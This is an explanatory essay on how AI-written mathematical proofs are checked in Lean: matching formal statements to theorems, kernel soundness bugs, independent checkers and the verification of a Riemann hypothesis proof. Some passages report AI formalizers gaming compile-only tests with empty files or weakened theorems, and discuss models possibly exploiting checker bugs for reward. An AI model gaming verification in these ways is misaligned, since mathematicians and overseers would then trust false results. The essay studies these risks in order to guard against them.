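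In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that the same method works for any claim that a computer could check quickly if it had the secret, provided secure encryption exists to act as the covers. A formal proof is a secret of this kind. In principle, a company could turn the claim "we have a Lean proof of this statement, no more than a million lines long" into a map that has a valid three-colouring only if the proof exists. Modern versions don't use maps, and they replace the conversation with a single file that anybody can check.

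People have already used the technique on security flaws. In 2023 Santiago Cuéllar and colleagues presented Cheesecloth, a tool that produces zero-knowledge proofs that a program contains a flaw. They demonstrated it on known flaws in old versions of widely used software. In March 2026 researchers at Google published a new, lower estimate of the size of quantum computer that would threaten the cryptography behind Bitcoin. They withheld the design on which the estimate rested, but supplied a zero-knowledge proof that they had a design of the stated size.

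Anthropic and OpenAI could not have copied this directly without revealing which algorithm has the weakness, which they also wanted to hide. A zero-knowledge proof conceals the argument but not the claim, and a precise claim would have to identify the algorithm. They could have proved something vaguer, such as that at least one algorithm on a list of ten has a weakness. They would also have needed to build the proof from cryptography that their discoveries don't affect.

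For ordinary theorems, mathematicians have good reason not to want zero-knowledge proofs. A company could use one to claim the solution to a famous problem and keep the method for its own use, which would worsen the two-tier system that AGMAI warns about. Tartaglia kept his method for solving cubic equations secret because it won him contests. After Gerolamo Cardano published it in 1545, together with his student Lodovico Ferrari's solution for equations of degree four, other mathematicians could start looking for a formula for degree five.

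## Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean?

Supporters of the first position accept a Lean proof only after somebody has confirmed that the formal statement is the theorem mathematicians had in mind. The kernel can't confirm this, and for many of the autumn's results nobody has yet done so.

Lean's manual distinguishes between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what the theorem means. It also classes unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious code, which it defines as code that goes out of its way to mislead the user.

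### Four questions about a Lean proof

On 12 November 2026, Buzzard published a post on Xena for people who read that a proof "is checked in Lean" and wonder what that tells them. He gave them four questions to ask, and nine days later the Lean and Mathlib communities used the same four to certify the Riemann proof:

1. **Does the formal statement match the theorem?** Somebody who knows both Lean and the mathematics has to read the statement and decide.
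2. **Does the code compile?** Lean has to process the whole project without errors.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** The theorem at the end of the project has to be the one that the reader approved, not a near relative.
4. **Is the proof valid?** The kernel, and preferably some independent checkers, have to accept every step.

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

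`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

The Lean statement means that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. Fermat was talking about positive numbers, so the statement needs an extra assumption that a, b and c are greater than 0. Lean still compiles the faulty version, because a false statement can be grammatical. Buzzard thinks any mathematician who knows Lean would notice the mistake.

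The second question is usually easy, but AI systems can write more code than an ordinary computer can handle. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat formalization, he put the code in a sandbox because an AI-written program could in theory delete his files. His machine soon ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

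A project can also compile without Lean checking the proof, if the build leaves out the file containing the main theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who believe they have proved something, tells them to make sure the build includes that file.

In his essay for Proofs and Prompts, Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who resists every claim until the argument forces acceptance. Friedman sees Lean as a mechanical skeptic. It checks individual steps very well, but a human skeptic would also object when somebody proves the wrong theorem.

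### Comparing a proof with a separate statement

Software can answer the third question if somebody has already dealt with the first. The usual tool is Comparator, which works with two files. The "Challenge" file contains the statement, without a proof, and should be short enough for a person to read. The "Solution" file contains the proof, which may be enormous. According to its page on Reservoir, a registry of Lean software, a successful run guarantees three things:

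- The theorem in the Solution file is the same as the one in the Challenge file.
- Its proof uses only the axioms that the user has permitted.
- The Lean kernel accepts it.

The tool also compares every definition that the statement relies on, according to a copy of its instructions on Ecosyste.ms. Without this step, an AI could keep the theorem's wording but change what one of its words means. The user should not compile the Solution file beforehand, because hostile code in it might alter the Challenge file. In a discussion preserved in the Zulip Chat Archive, a Lean user argues that the comparison is worth running even if the Solution file has already been compiled or somebody has extracted the Challenge file from a finished proof, because readers at least get a short file they can inspect.

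For the Riemann hypothesis, the comparison was straightforward. Mathlib already had a formal statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined long before there was a proof. Volunteers put the statement in a file that imported only Mathlib, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

Comparator can't check whether the Challenge file is right. If both files contained Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat, the tool would report a match. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny demonstrates this with small files that appear to prove absurdities such as 2 + 2 = 5. In some of them the trick is in a definition, and those files pass every automated check, so only a person who reads the definitions will catch them.

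The separate statement therefore has to come from a reliable source. In January 2026, Lean users discussed someone's claim to have settled the Navier–Stokes problem using a formal statement from a public collection. One of them, Tomas Skrivan, remembered the collection as mostly AI-generated and asked whether any expert had checked it. Skrivan concluded that the statement was wrong (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026).

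### How often AI gets a statement wrong

Small changes in wording can make a formal statement false or trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the extreme value theorem, which states that a continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, one that is closed and bounded) reaches a maximum. The correct version assumes that the set is nonempty. The second version omits that assumption and is false, because a function on the empty set has no maximum. The third amounts to the claim that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large, which is trivially true because the two points can be the same.

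Some of Lean's conventions, though convenient for programmers, can also change a theorem's meaning without causing an error message. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and any number divided by 0 is also 0. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched for such errors in five collections of formal statements used to test AI provers, covering about 10,000 problems if later editions are counted. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings and in 398 cases produced a machine-checkable demonstration that something was wrong, such as a counterexample. These figures aren't an error rate, because many problems appear in several editions and many warnings are harmless.

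One example is a problem about the smallest period of a repeating sequence. The formal version assumed that no smaller number was a period, but it allowed 0, and every sequence trivially repeats with period 0. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and since anything follows from a contradiction, a prover could "solve" the problem without addressing the intended question.

AI systems can also satisfy a test without doing the task. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a system that formalized theorems from articles and counted a file as a success if it compiled. In the first run, all five files were empty. As the developers required some content and tightened the instructions, new failures replaced the old ones. The system wrote a correct definition but left out the theorem, and it reduced an "if and only if" theorem to one direction.

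The best measurements come from *Beyond Compilation*, in which Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to write 227 statements from four university textbooks in Lean, without proofs. A statement passed if it compiled and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. Human reviewers then checked samples of the results. They also checked every statement from the group's main system, an agent built on GPT-5.2, that compiled but that the two scoring models rejected.

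That agent's statements compiled for 87.2% of the theorems but passed for only 57.7%. The human reviewers confirmed most of the rejections. A majority of them judged that at least 54 of the 198 compiled statements (27%) differed in meaning from the textbook.

The group also tested which of the agent's tools were responsible. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and 45 of them passed the comparison. When it could see Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and 127 passed. But a model that is told only that its code doesn't compile can fix the problem by changing the theorem, and the number of statements that compiled but failed the comparison also rose, from 9 to 76.

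Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, working without tools, each produced statements that compiled for about 95% of the theorems. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, rejected 54 of these statements, but a review by two other AI runs found only four real translation errors among them, about 1% of what the two models wrote. The same kind of review found such errors in about 13% of what GPT-5.2 wrote without tools.

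The true rate for the newer models is probably somewhat higher than 1%, because nobody reviewed the statements that the judge accepted, Opus reviewed some of its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Textbook theorems are also easier to state than research results, because Mathlib is more likely to contain the definitions. But the 27% figure comes from an older system, so it doesn't describe what AI does at the end of 2026.

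People disagree about these judgements too. One textbook theorem says that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The agent's formal version is false, because Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but does not contain the identity. Three reviewers scored this version 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. Human approval of a formal statement is worth more if the reader has looked for a counterexample.

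### When the Lean code proves a different theorem

The October release raised a simpler problem. Buzzard counts 290 papers in it with Lean code, and in about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalizations were finished and included whatever it had.

His example is a paper on Lech's conjecture, which has been open since 1960. The conjecture is that the multiplicity of a ring, a number that measures how badly behaved the corresponding shape is at a point, cannot go down when the ring is replaced by a larger one of a suitable kind. OpenAI's paper claims a proof of the whole conjecture. The main theorem in the Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself, so a reader who saw that the paper "comes with Lean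 code" would be wrong to conclude that a machine had checked Lech's conjecture. On Mastodon, the user theHigherGeometer (2026) suspects the same problem with the paper on the homotopy hypothesis.

Catalogues can also make it unclear which theorem Lean has checked. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, sorts part of the release into families of related papers and puts a "Lean" badge on each family that has a formalization, but a family may contain several papers.

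Excluding the 38 papers leaves about 250, roughly a third of the release. Four days after publication, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Buzzard wrote in November that nobody had yet run the tests systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures. For most of these papers, one specialist could probably settle the first question in an afternoon.

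Even when the formal statement matches the informal one, the Lean proof may differ from the prose proof. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a deliberately wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked ChatGPT to turn this argument into Lean, and it returned a correct proof that used the right factors. Lean's check confirmed the theorem, but the prose proof was still wrong.

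Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and the Lean code. A lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to some order using derivatives of the input up to four orders higher. The closest Lean result uses five orders higher, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. None of this affects the final theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to use the stronger lemma can't cite the Lean code as support for it.

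They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem for every input. The result covers every text that anyone could write, including endlessly ambiguous ones. It rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it has little bearing on how hard it is to check a single theorem whose meaning specialists already agree on.

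### Statements that need thousands of lines

Buzzard's Fermat example fits on one line because Mathlib already defines whole numbers and powers. Other theorems use concepts that Mathlib doesn't have yet, so somebody has to define them first, and the reader has to check those definitions as well.

| Theorem | What a reader must check beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Nothing, because the statement is in Mathlib |
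| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture | Over 10,000 lines of code |

The Hodge conjecture concerns how the topology of certain shapes relates to the smaller shapes inside them that are defined by polynomial equations. A proposed formal statement, submitted to a collection of conjectures that Google DeepMind maintains, needs 10,000 lines of code because Mathlib lacks basic ingredients, such as the map that connects these smaller shapes to the topology. The code contains only what is needed to state the conjecture, not a proof of it.

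The classification is a harder case because it already has a proof in Lean. On 26 October 2026, the company Axiom announced that dozens of AI agents, directed by its engineers and mathematicians, had formalized it in 24 days. The formalization is about 43.1 million lines long, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Most of the 26 exceptions in the classification, called sporadic groups, are not in Mathlib. Axiom's statement takes its definitions from Tau Ceti, a library in which AI systems write the code and run the review, as Reservoir describes. People set the library's goals and can report problems.

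The file with the statement depends on more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

Such libraries will grow. Hales mentions a project, launched in September, that aims to translate "all known math" into formal code. *The Faithfulness Gap* warns that as AI-written statements enter libraries, people will cite trivial facts as if they were deep theorems. Later Lean proofs would still be valid, because each uses only what the library has proved, but people who search for a theorem by name and trust what they find could be misled.

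### Whether a proof is evidence for its own definitions

Buzzard says that by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement of the classification is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. He is partly right. A valid proof rules out any mistake that would make the statement false, but not one that makes it too easy to prove.

| Faulty statement | Effect of the mistake | Could it get past Lean with a proof? |
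|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem with zero allowed | False | No |
| Extreme value theorem with the empty set allowed | False | No |
| Extreme value theorem with the points chosen in the wrong order | Trivially true | Yes |
| Smallest period with zero allowed | Assumptions contradict each other | Yes |

The error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured don't carry over directly to theorems with proofs, because some of the wrong statements in their study, such as the one about matrices, are false and could never have been proved. The mistakes that remain in a proved theorem make it weaker than its name suggests.

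The classification is unusually well protected against the first kind of mistake. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues state the theorem in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* as showing that every finite simple group is on the list. If Axiom's definition of one sporadic group mistakenly described some other group, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof could exist. Axiom's proof therefore rules out any mistake that leaves a group out.

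It doesn't rule out a list that is too generous. If the definition of one entry were so loose that other groups also fitted it, the theorem would still be true but weaker. In the extreme case, an entry that allowed "any simple group with more than a million elements" would make nearly the whole proof unnecessary. Axiom's agents clearly had no such shortcut, since they needed 43 million lines and had to deal with 34 noteworthy problems in the published literature, including one in an important step known as the Unbalanced Group Theorem. But a slightly loose definition of a single group would affect only a small part of the proof, and it would have made that part easier for an agent that was stuck on it.

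Buzzard's remark is thus good evidence that Axiom has proved something very close to the classification, and weaker evidence that all 26 sporadic groups are defined correctly. Mathematicians could check those definitions by proving in Lean that each one gives a simple group with the right number of elements. That would be enough, because no other finite simple group has the same number of elements as a sporadic one.

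Much of the material for this already exists. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) separately builds 15 of the 26 sporadic groups, along with eight of the infinite families, and proves their sizes and simplicity. If somebody proved in Lean that Axiom's versions are the same groups as Höhn's, a mistake could survive only if it occurred in both projects. The other 11 sporadic groups include the largest, the Monster, which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements and would probably take the most work.

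People should also read the 5,600 lines. At the reading speed used to estimate 13 years for the original Riemann code, this would take little more than a day. Comparing each definition with the literature would take far longer, but a few group theorists who know Lean could probably do it in weeks. For conjectures, mathematicians can do this reading before anyone has a proof that depends on a particular wording, as number theorists did for the Riemann hypothesis.

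## Can the checker be wrong?

Even after readers agree on a formal statement, they rely on a program to check its proof. Like any program, Lean's kernel can contain mistakes, and people working with AI found several in the summer of 2026.

### What a soundness bug is

In Lean, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns a proof of A into a proof of B. To use it, an author has to supply a proof of A, and the kernel checks that the proof supplied is a proof of exactly A. A long proof contains a huge number of steps but only a few kinds of step, so the kernel can be a fairly short program. People can examine a short program closely, which is why they trust the kernel more than the rest of Lean.

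A soundness bug is a mistake that lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Even a small one is serious, because Lean has a statement called `False` that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows. Someone who gets the kernel to accept a proof of `False` can therefore prove anything, including both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation.

Such a bug does no harm to proofs that don't rely on it. After repairing the kernel, people can recheck old proofs with it. Version 4.35.0 of the official kernel, released after the summer's repairs, still accepts all of Mathlib, according to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests proof checkers.

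### Why people check proofs outside Lean

A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it. Mathematicians use them to create new notation and automate dull steps, but a dishonest author could use one to tamper with the kernel's memory or files on the reader's computer.

The Lean manual therefore recommends Comparator for proofs from untrusted sources. Comparator builds the project in a sandbox and exports the finished proof as a file of plain data. The kernel then checks the whole file outside the sandbox. The file contains nothing that can run, so the author's programs can no longer interfere with the check.

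Anyone can write a program that reads the exported file, and several people have. The official kernel is written in C++. Chris Bailey wrote a separate checker called nanoda in Rust, and Mario Carneiro wrote one called lean4lean in Lean itself. Lean (2026) explained in a June slide presentation that when two kernels disagree about a proof, the disagreement exposes a bug that neither would have caught alone.

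Ordinary testing is less useful for finding soundness bugs. *Lean4Lean* (2024), the paper on Carneiro's checker, points out that these bugs are rare and tend to involve errors the developer never thought of and so never wrote a test for.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The summer's first bug, a soundness bug in the Lean kernel, attracted little attention. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Lean developers fixed it on 22 July. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a hostile program in the same process as the kernel. According to the Lean release notes, an attacker who could do that already had cruder ways to cheat, and the bug did not affect people who used Comparator.

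Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception. Kumar's code had no gaps marked for later completion, and both Lean and a recent version of nanoda accepted it.

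Kumar is a co-author of Candle, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light that comes with a proof of its own correctness. His company uses Candle, and *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, an essay published that September, describes the disproof as a cheeky part of the company's launch.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The Lean developers posted a fix an hour later. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition called a nested inductive type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The mistake was in the program, not in the logic it implements. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the bad definition, but Kumar's code sent it straight to the kernel.

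Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel missed, but the version that accepted the disproof had an unrelated bug, and the false proof exploited both flaws. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report, so users with the latest version were protected. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that his AI model had seen Chen's report.

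Some people suggested restricting the programs that a Lean file can run, so that nobody could send a definition directly to the kernel. De Moura called this misguided. An attacker could still write a bad file some other way, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

### The bug hunt in August

The Lean developers then looked for more bugs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped them, using an AI specialized in cybersecurity, and found further programming mistakes in the kernel. The developers had fixed all of these by 1 August, when de Moura published his account, and he reported that nanoda caught every one. On 24 August he published a second account, of a wider search for soundness bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bug discoveries that year in the kernel, in the other Lean checkers and in other proof assistants.

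Other bugs were outside the kernel, in Lean's runtime, the code that supports every Lean program while it runs. *who watches the watchers* describes one from April, a buffer overflow, in which a program reaches outside the memory set aside for it. In September the security company Trail of Bits produced a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean displayed as checked. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces it to a mistake in how the runtime handles text, which the company had found with GPT-5.6. The mistake affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version later used to compile the Riemann proof.

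### Paulson's criticism

Lawrence Paulson of the University of Cambridge, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the Collatz episode within days, publishing *Why is it all in the kernel?* in July (Paulson, 2026). He said he was not writing to gloat, since people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, but he had two complaints about the way Lean works.

Paulson thinks Lean's kernel does too much. In Isabelle and HOL Light, the kernel has only a few basic rules, and people build everything else from them, including the kind of definition that caused the Collatz bug. A mistake in one of those constructions can't produce a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step. Lean's kernel accepts such definitions directly, so it needs more code, and a mistake in that code can be a soundness bug. Paulson admits that building definitions from basic rules is hard work.

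Paulson also thinks there is no need to store proofs. Half a century ago, Robin Milner worked out an alternative in which the programming language guarantees that only the kernel can create an object labelled "theorem". Once the kernel has approved a step, the computer can discard it. Lean keeps every step so that other programs can recheck them. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and then finding that the spare doesn't work either. He was "not aware of a single instance" in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel.

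Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* compares the two designs and concludes that neither is automatically sound. A single wrong rule in the kernel is enough to make Milner's design unsound too.

In his account two days later, De Moura answered the complaint about stored proofs without mentioning Paulson. Nanoda had caught all of Selsam's bugs, so there were now several instances of the kind Paulson had never seen, although they came from a deliberate search and not from someone trying to pass off a false proof as real. The Collatz disproof had needed separate bugs in two programs. De Moura also argued that storing proofs lets people isolate the kernel from the code that produced them. This matters most when an AI wrote the code. Under Milner's design, anyone else who wanted to recheck the theorem would have to run the AI's programs again.

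The Lean developers have moved towards Paulson's position on the size of the kernel. They have begun to simplify the logic that a checker must implement, and de Moura reports that Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels. In August Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, released a tool that takes an approach very close to Paulson's honest toil. It rebuilds all of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that the results behave correctly.

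Paulson is also right that stored proofs are expensive. The exported Riemann proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes.

### How much a second checker adds

The value of a second checker depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two checkers each wrongly accept one false proof in 1,000, and that both check the same million false proofs. They would both accept about one of those proofs if their errors were independent, but about 1,000 if they made the same mistakes.

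The first checker accepts 1,000 of the million false proofs. If the second checker's mistakes have nothing to do with the first's, it will accept about one of those 1,000, so together the two checkers miss about one false proof in a million.

Now suppose the second programmer copied some of the first one's code, so that half of the false proofs that get past the first checker also get past the second for the same reason. About 500 proofs, or one in 2,000, now get past both. The second checker is as accurate on its own as before, but adding it only halves the risk.

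Carneiro based Lean4lean's handling of inductive types on the official kernel, and de Moura confirmed that Lean4lean had the same Collatz bug. Bailey wrote nanoda separately, and it had a different bug. Even programmers who share no code can overlook the same unusual case, so real checkers are probably never fully independent.

The calculation also assumes that false proofs turn up at random. An author who wants to cheat can try one false proof after another and publish the first that both checkers accept. The error rates then matter less than whether such a proof exists and how hard it is to find. Kumar's disproof was such a proof, because the versions of Lean and nanoda from before the repairs both accepted it.

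Each additional checker makes such a proof harder to find. By late November the Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 checkers, written in languages as different as Rust, Haskell and COBOL. It tests each checker on 97 invalid proofs, and the current versions of the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean reject all 97. But the people who collect the tests can include only the tricks they have thought of.

### Checkers that come with a proof

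A more reliable solution is to prove that a checker never accepts a false proof. Carneiro had spent years trying to do this for lean4lean. When the Collatz bug appeared, his proof didn't yet cover inductive types, and de Moura says Carneiro would have found the bug when he reached that part.

Breitner wanted something sooner, so on 30 July he asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use and he gave it up. His next checker, con-leche, has a proof that covers all its future decisions, so it doesn't have to justify them one by one. It can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

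The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a file, everything in the file can be interpreted as sets. Each statement corresponds to a set, and each proof of the statement corresponds to a member of that set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False`.

The guarantee covers only proofs that con-leche accepts. The checker may decline a proof that uses a feature it doesn't support, even if the proof is valid. In the Lean Kernel Arena, it rejects 94 of the 97 invalid proofs and declines the other three.

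The argument still assumes that set theory, with the very large infinities that Lean's logic needs, contains no contradiction. Mathematicians can't remove every assumption of this kind, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. The argument is also slightly circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A soundness bug in that kernel could in theory have let a faulty proof through.

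The proof is also about con-leche's source code, but a computer runs a translation of that code made by Lean's compiler and relies on Lean's runtime, either of which could introduce an error. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved with a tool called Aeneas that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. De Moura recommends using both checkers because he thinks Lean's compiler or runtime is very unlikely to have the same bug as Rust's. Neither proof covers a faulty processor or memory chip, but repeating the check on different machines can guard against those.

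### Whether it matters that Claude wrote con-leche

According to de Moura, Claude wrote con-leche and the proof of its consistency "under heavy supervision" by Breitner. A month after con-leche's release, people used it to check Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A suspicious reader might wonder whether a model could leave a flaw in a checker and exploit it later.

The first position's main argument applies here. People don't have to trust Claude, because the kernel checked the proof about con-leche step by step. An opening could survive only if the kernel had missed an error in that proof, or if it lay in something the proof doesn't cover, such as the compiler. As with any formal statement, somebody also has to confirm that the theorem about con-leche states what was intended. Breitner's supervision was partly for this purpose, and the Lean developers have published an outline of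 the proof that other logicians can examine.

People can also set con-leche aside, because the official kernel and nanoda accepted the Riemann proof too, and both existed before it. But they would then lose some reassurance about Lean's logic itself. Carneiro proved an earlier version of that logic sound, but Lean 4 added nested inductive types, and his proof doesn't directly apply to them. For the current logic, people are relying on a proof that Claude wrote and a machine checked. Breitner mentions rumours that AI has now completed the theory behind lean4lean, which would give them a second proof.

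### How people checked the Riemann proof

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean on 20 November, in 175,187 files, or modules. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began checking them the same day, using Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to run the checks. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the results as of 22:05 UTC that evening, along with the logs and files needed to repeat the work.

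All the modules compiled without an error. Sutherland then looked for extra assumptions, since an author can "prove" anything by adding it as an axiom. The five main theorems use only the three axioms that are standard in Lean:

- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- It is possible to choose an element from any nonempty collection.
- When mathematicians group objects that they regard as equivalent, equivalent objects become equal.

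He also compared 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical, so nobody had altered the definition of the Riemann hypothesis or anything else in the library. The checkers gave these results:

| Checker | What it checked | Result on 20 November | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Every module | Accepted | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda | The full exported proof | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
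| con-leche, newest version | The full exported proof | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Every module | Accepted | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
| con-leche and con-ron, versions supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | The full exported proof | Declined | – |
| Official kernel | The full exported proof | Still running | – |

The older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it, not because they had found a mistake. Lean4lean stopped on five modules when it reached its usual step limit, and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

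The remaining results arrived overnight. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers written by other people had accepted the exported proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code on their own machines and got the same exported file, so a hardware fault is an implausible explanation.

Lean 4.33.1, which compiled the proof, still had the text-handling bug that Trail of Bits found. This doesn't weaken the result. Nanoda is written in Rust and doesn't use Lean's runtime, and Sutherland's instructions build con-leche with Lean 4.36.0, which was released after the bug was fixed. If the bug had let an invalid step into the exported file, both checkers would still have had to accept it because of separate faults.

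### Whether an AI would exploit a bug without being asked

Some people worry that an AI told to prove a hard theorem might look for a bug in the checker instead, a concern Breitner calls theoretical. By December he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky.

His experience is useful evidence, because he works on the checkers and reviewed the Collatz fix, but he can report only what he has seen. *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* raises the possibility that a model trying to cheat in training found some of the bugs OpenAI reported, though it offers no evidence for this. Companies train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and a model that found a soundness bug would get the same reward for less work.

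The essay's two authors have a $256 bet. One predicts that by September 2027 somebody will publish a flawed AI-written Lean proof of an important result that passes Comparator, and that experts who examine it will need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. The other expects more bugs and cheating but thinks the experts will be quicker. A false proof that gets past the kernel usually looks odd in some other way. For example, Lean reports an error when somebody writes out the bad definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code.

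### Where the remaining doubt lies

Very little doubt remains about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An invalid proof would have had to get past the official kernel, nanoda and two checkers that have themselves been proved correct. Lean's logic could be at fault only if the set theory behind those correctness proofs contained a contradiction, which would affect much more of mathematics than this theorem. Hardly any published theorem has had its steps checked so thoroughly.

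Proofs that have had only the basic check leave more room for doubt. These include the Lean proofs in the October release, which had not yet been systematically tested when Buzzard wrote about them on Xena. Anyone with a large enough computer can now do much of this testing with a single command, which exports a project and runs it through the official kernel and the four others that come with Lean.

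The biggest projects may be harder to recheck. Sutherland's instructions for the Riemann proof call for about 100 gigabytes of memory. De Moura mentions another project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion lines. He says the current way of using external checkers can't handle developments of that size. Until the Lean developers find a better way, people may have to rely on the official kernel alone for some of the longest AI-written proofs.

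## What to believe about proofs written only in prose

A kernel can check only proofs written as code. Most AI-written proofs exist only in prose, including about two thirds of the manuscripts in the October release. In notes published with the files, OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*). Anyone who wants to use one of these papers has to judge it by how similar proofs have fared and by who has read it.

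### The record of the October release

The table gives the main counts for the release, mostly from Leech and colleagues.

| | Count |
|---|---|
| Problems posed | About 4,000 |
| Groups of results, roughly one per problem | 372 |
| Claimed as full solutions | 63% of the 372, or about 234 |
| Claimed as solutions of special cases | 27%, or about 100 |
| Manuscripts | 722 at release, 719 after withdrawals |
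| Manuscripts with Lean code | 42% or 45% |
| Withdrawn by 10 October | 3 |
| Repaired by 10 October | 14 |

The two Lean percentages probably measure different things. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean certificates four days after the release. Buzzard's 45%, which he gave on Xena in November, was a rough figure for papers with "some Lean code". He also counts 290 such papers, which would be 40%. OpenAI had said it would keep adding formalizations, so the number may also have grown between the two counts. The difference hardly matters, because in some of these papers the code proves something other than the main theorem. If those papers are not counted as formalized, about 470 manuscripts have only a prose argument for their main claim.

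OpenAI withdrew the three papers within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

Other papers in the release depend on each other in the same way. One contains a claimed proof that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. This question is known as Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions. The proof is 62 pages long and uses two other new papers from the release, and nobody had confirmed either of them when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers had a 90% chance of being right, and their errors were unrelated, the whole argument would have about a 73% chance of being right.

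Of the 722 papers, 17 (2.4%) had been withdrawn or repaired. That is a minimum, because hardly anyone had read the papers closely by then. Henry Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen of the problems, said in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the write-ups "vary wildly in quality" and that going through the proofs would take months.

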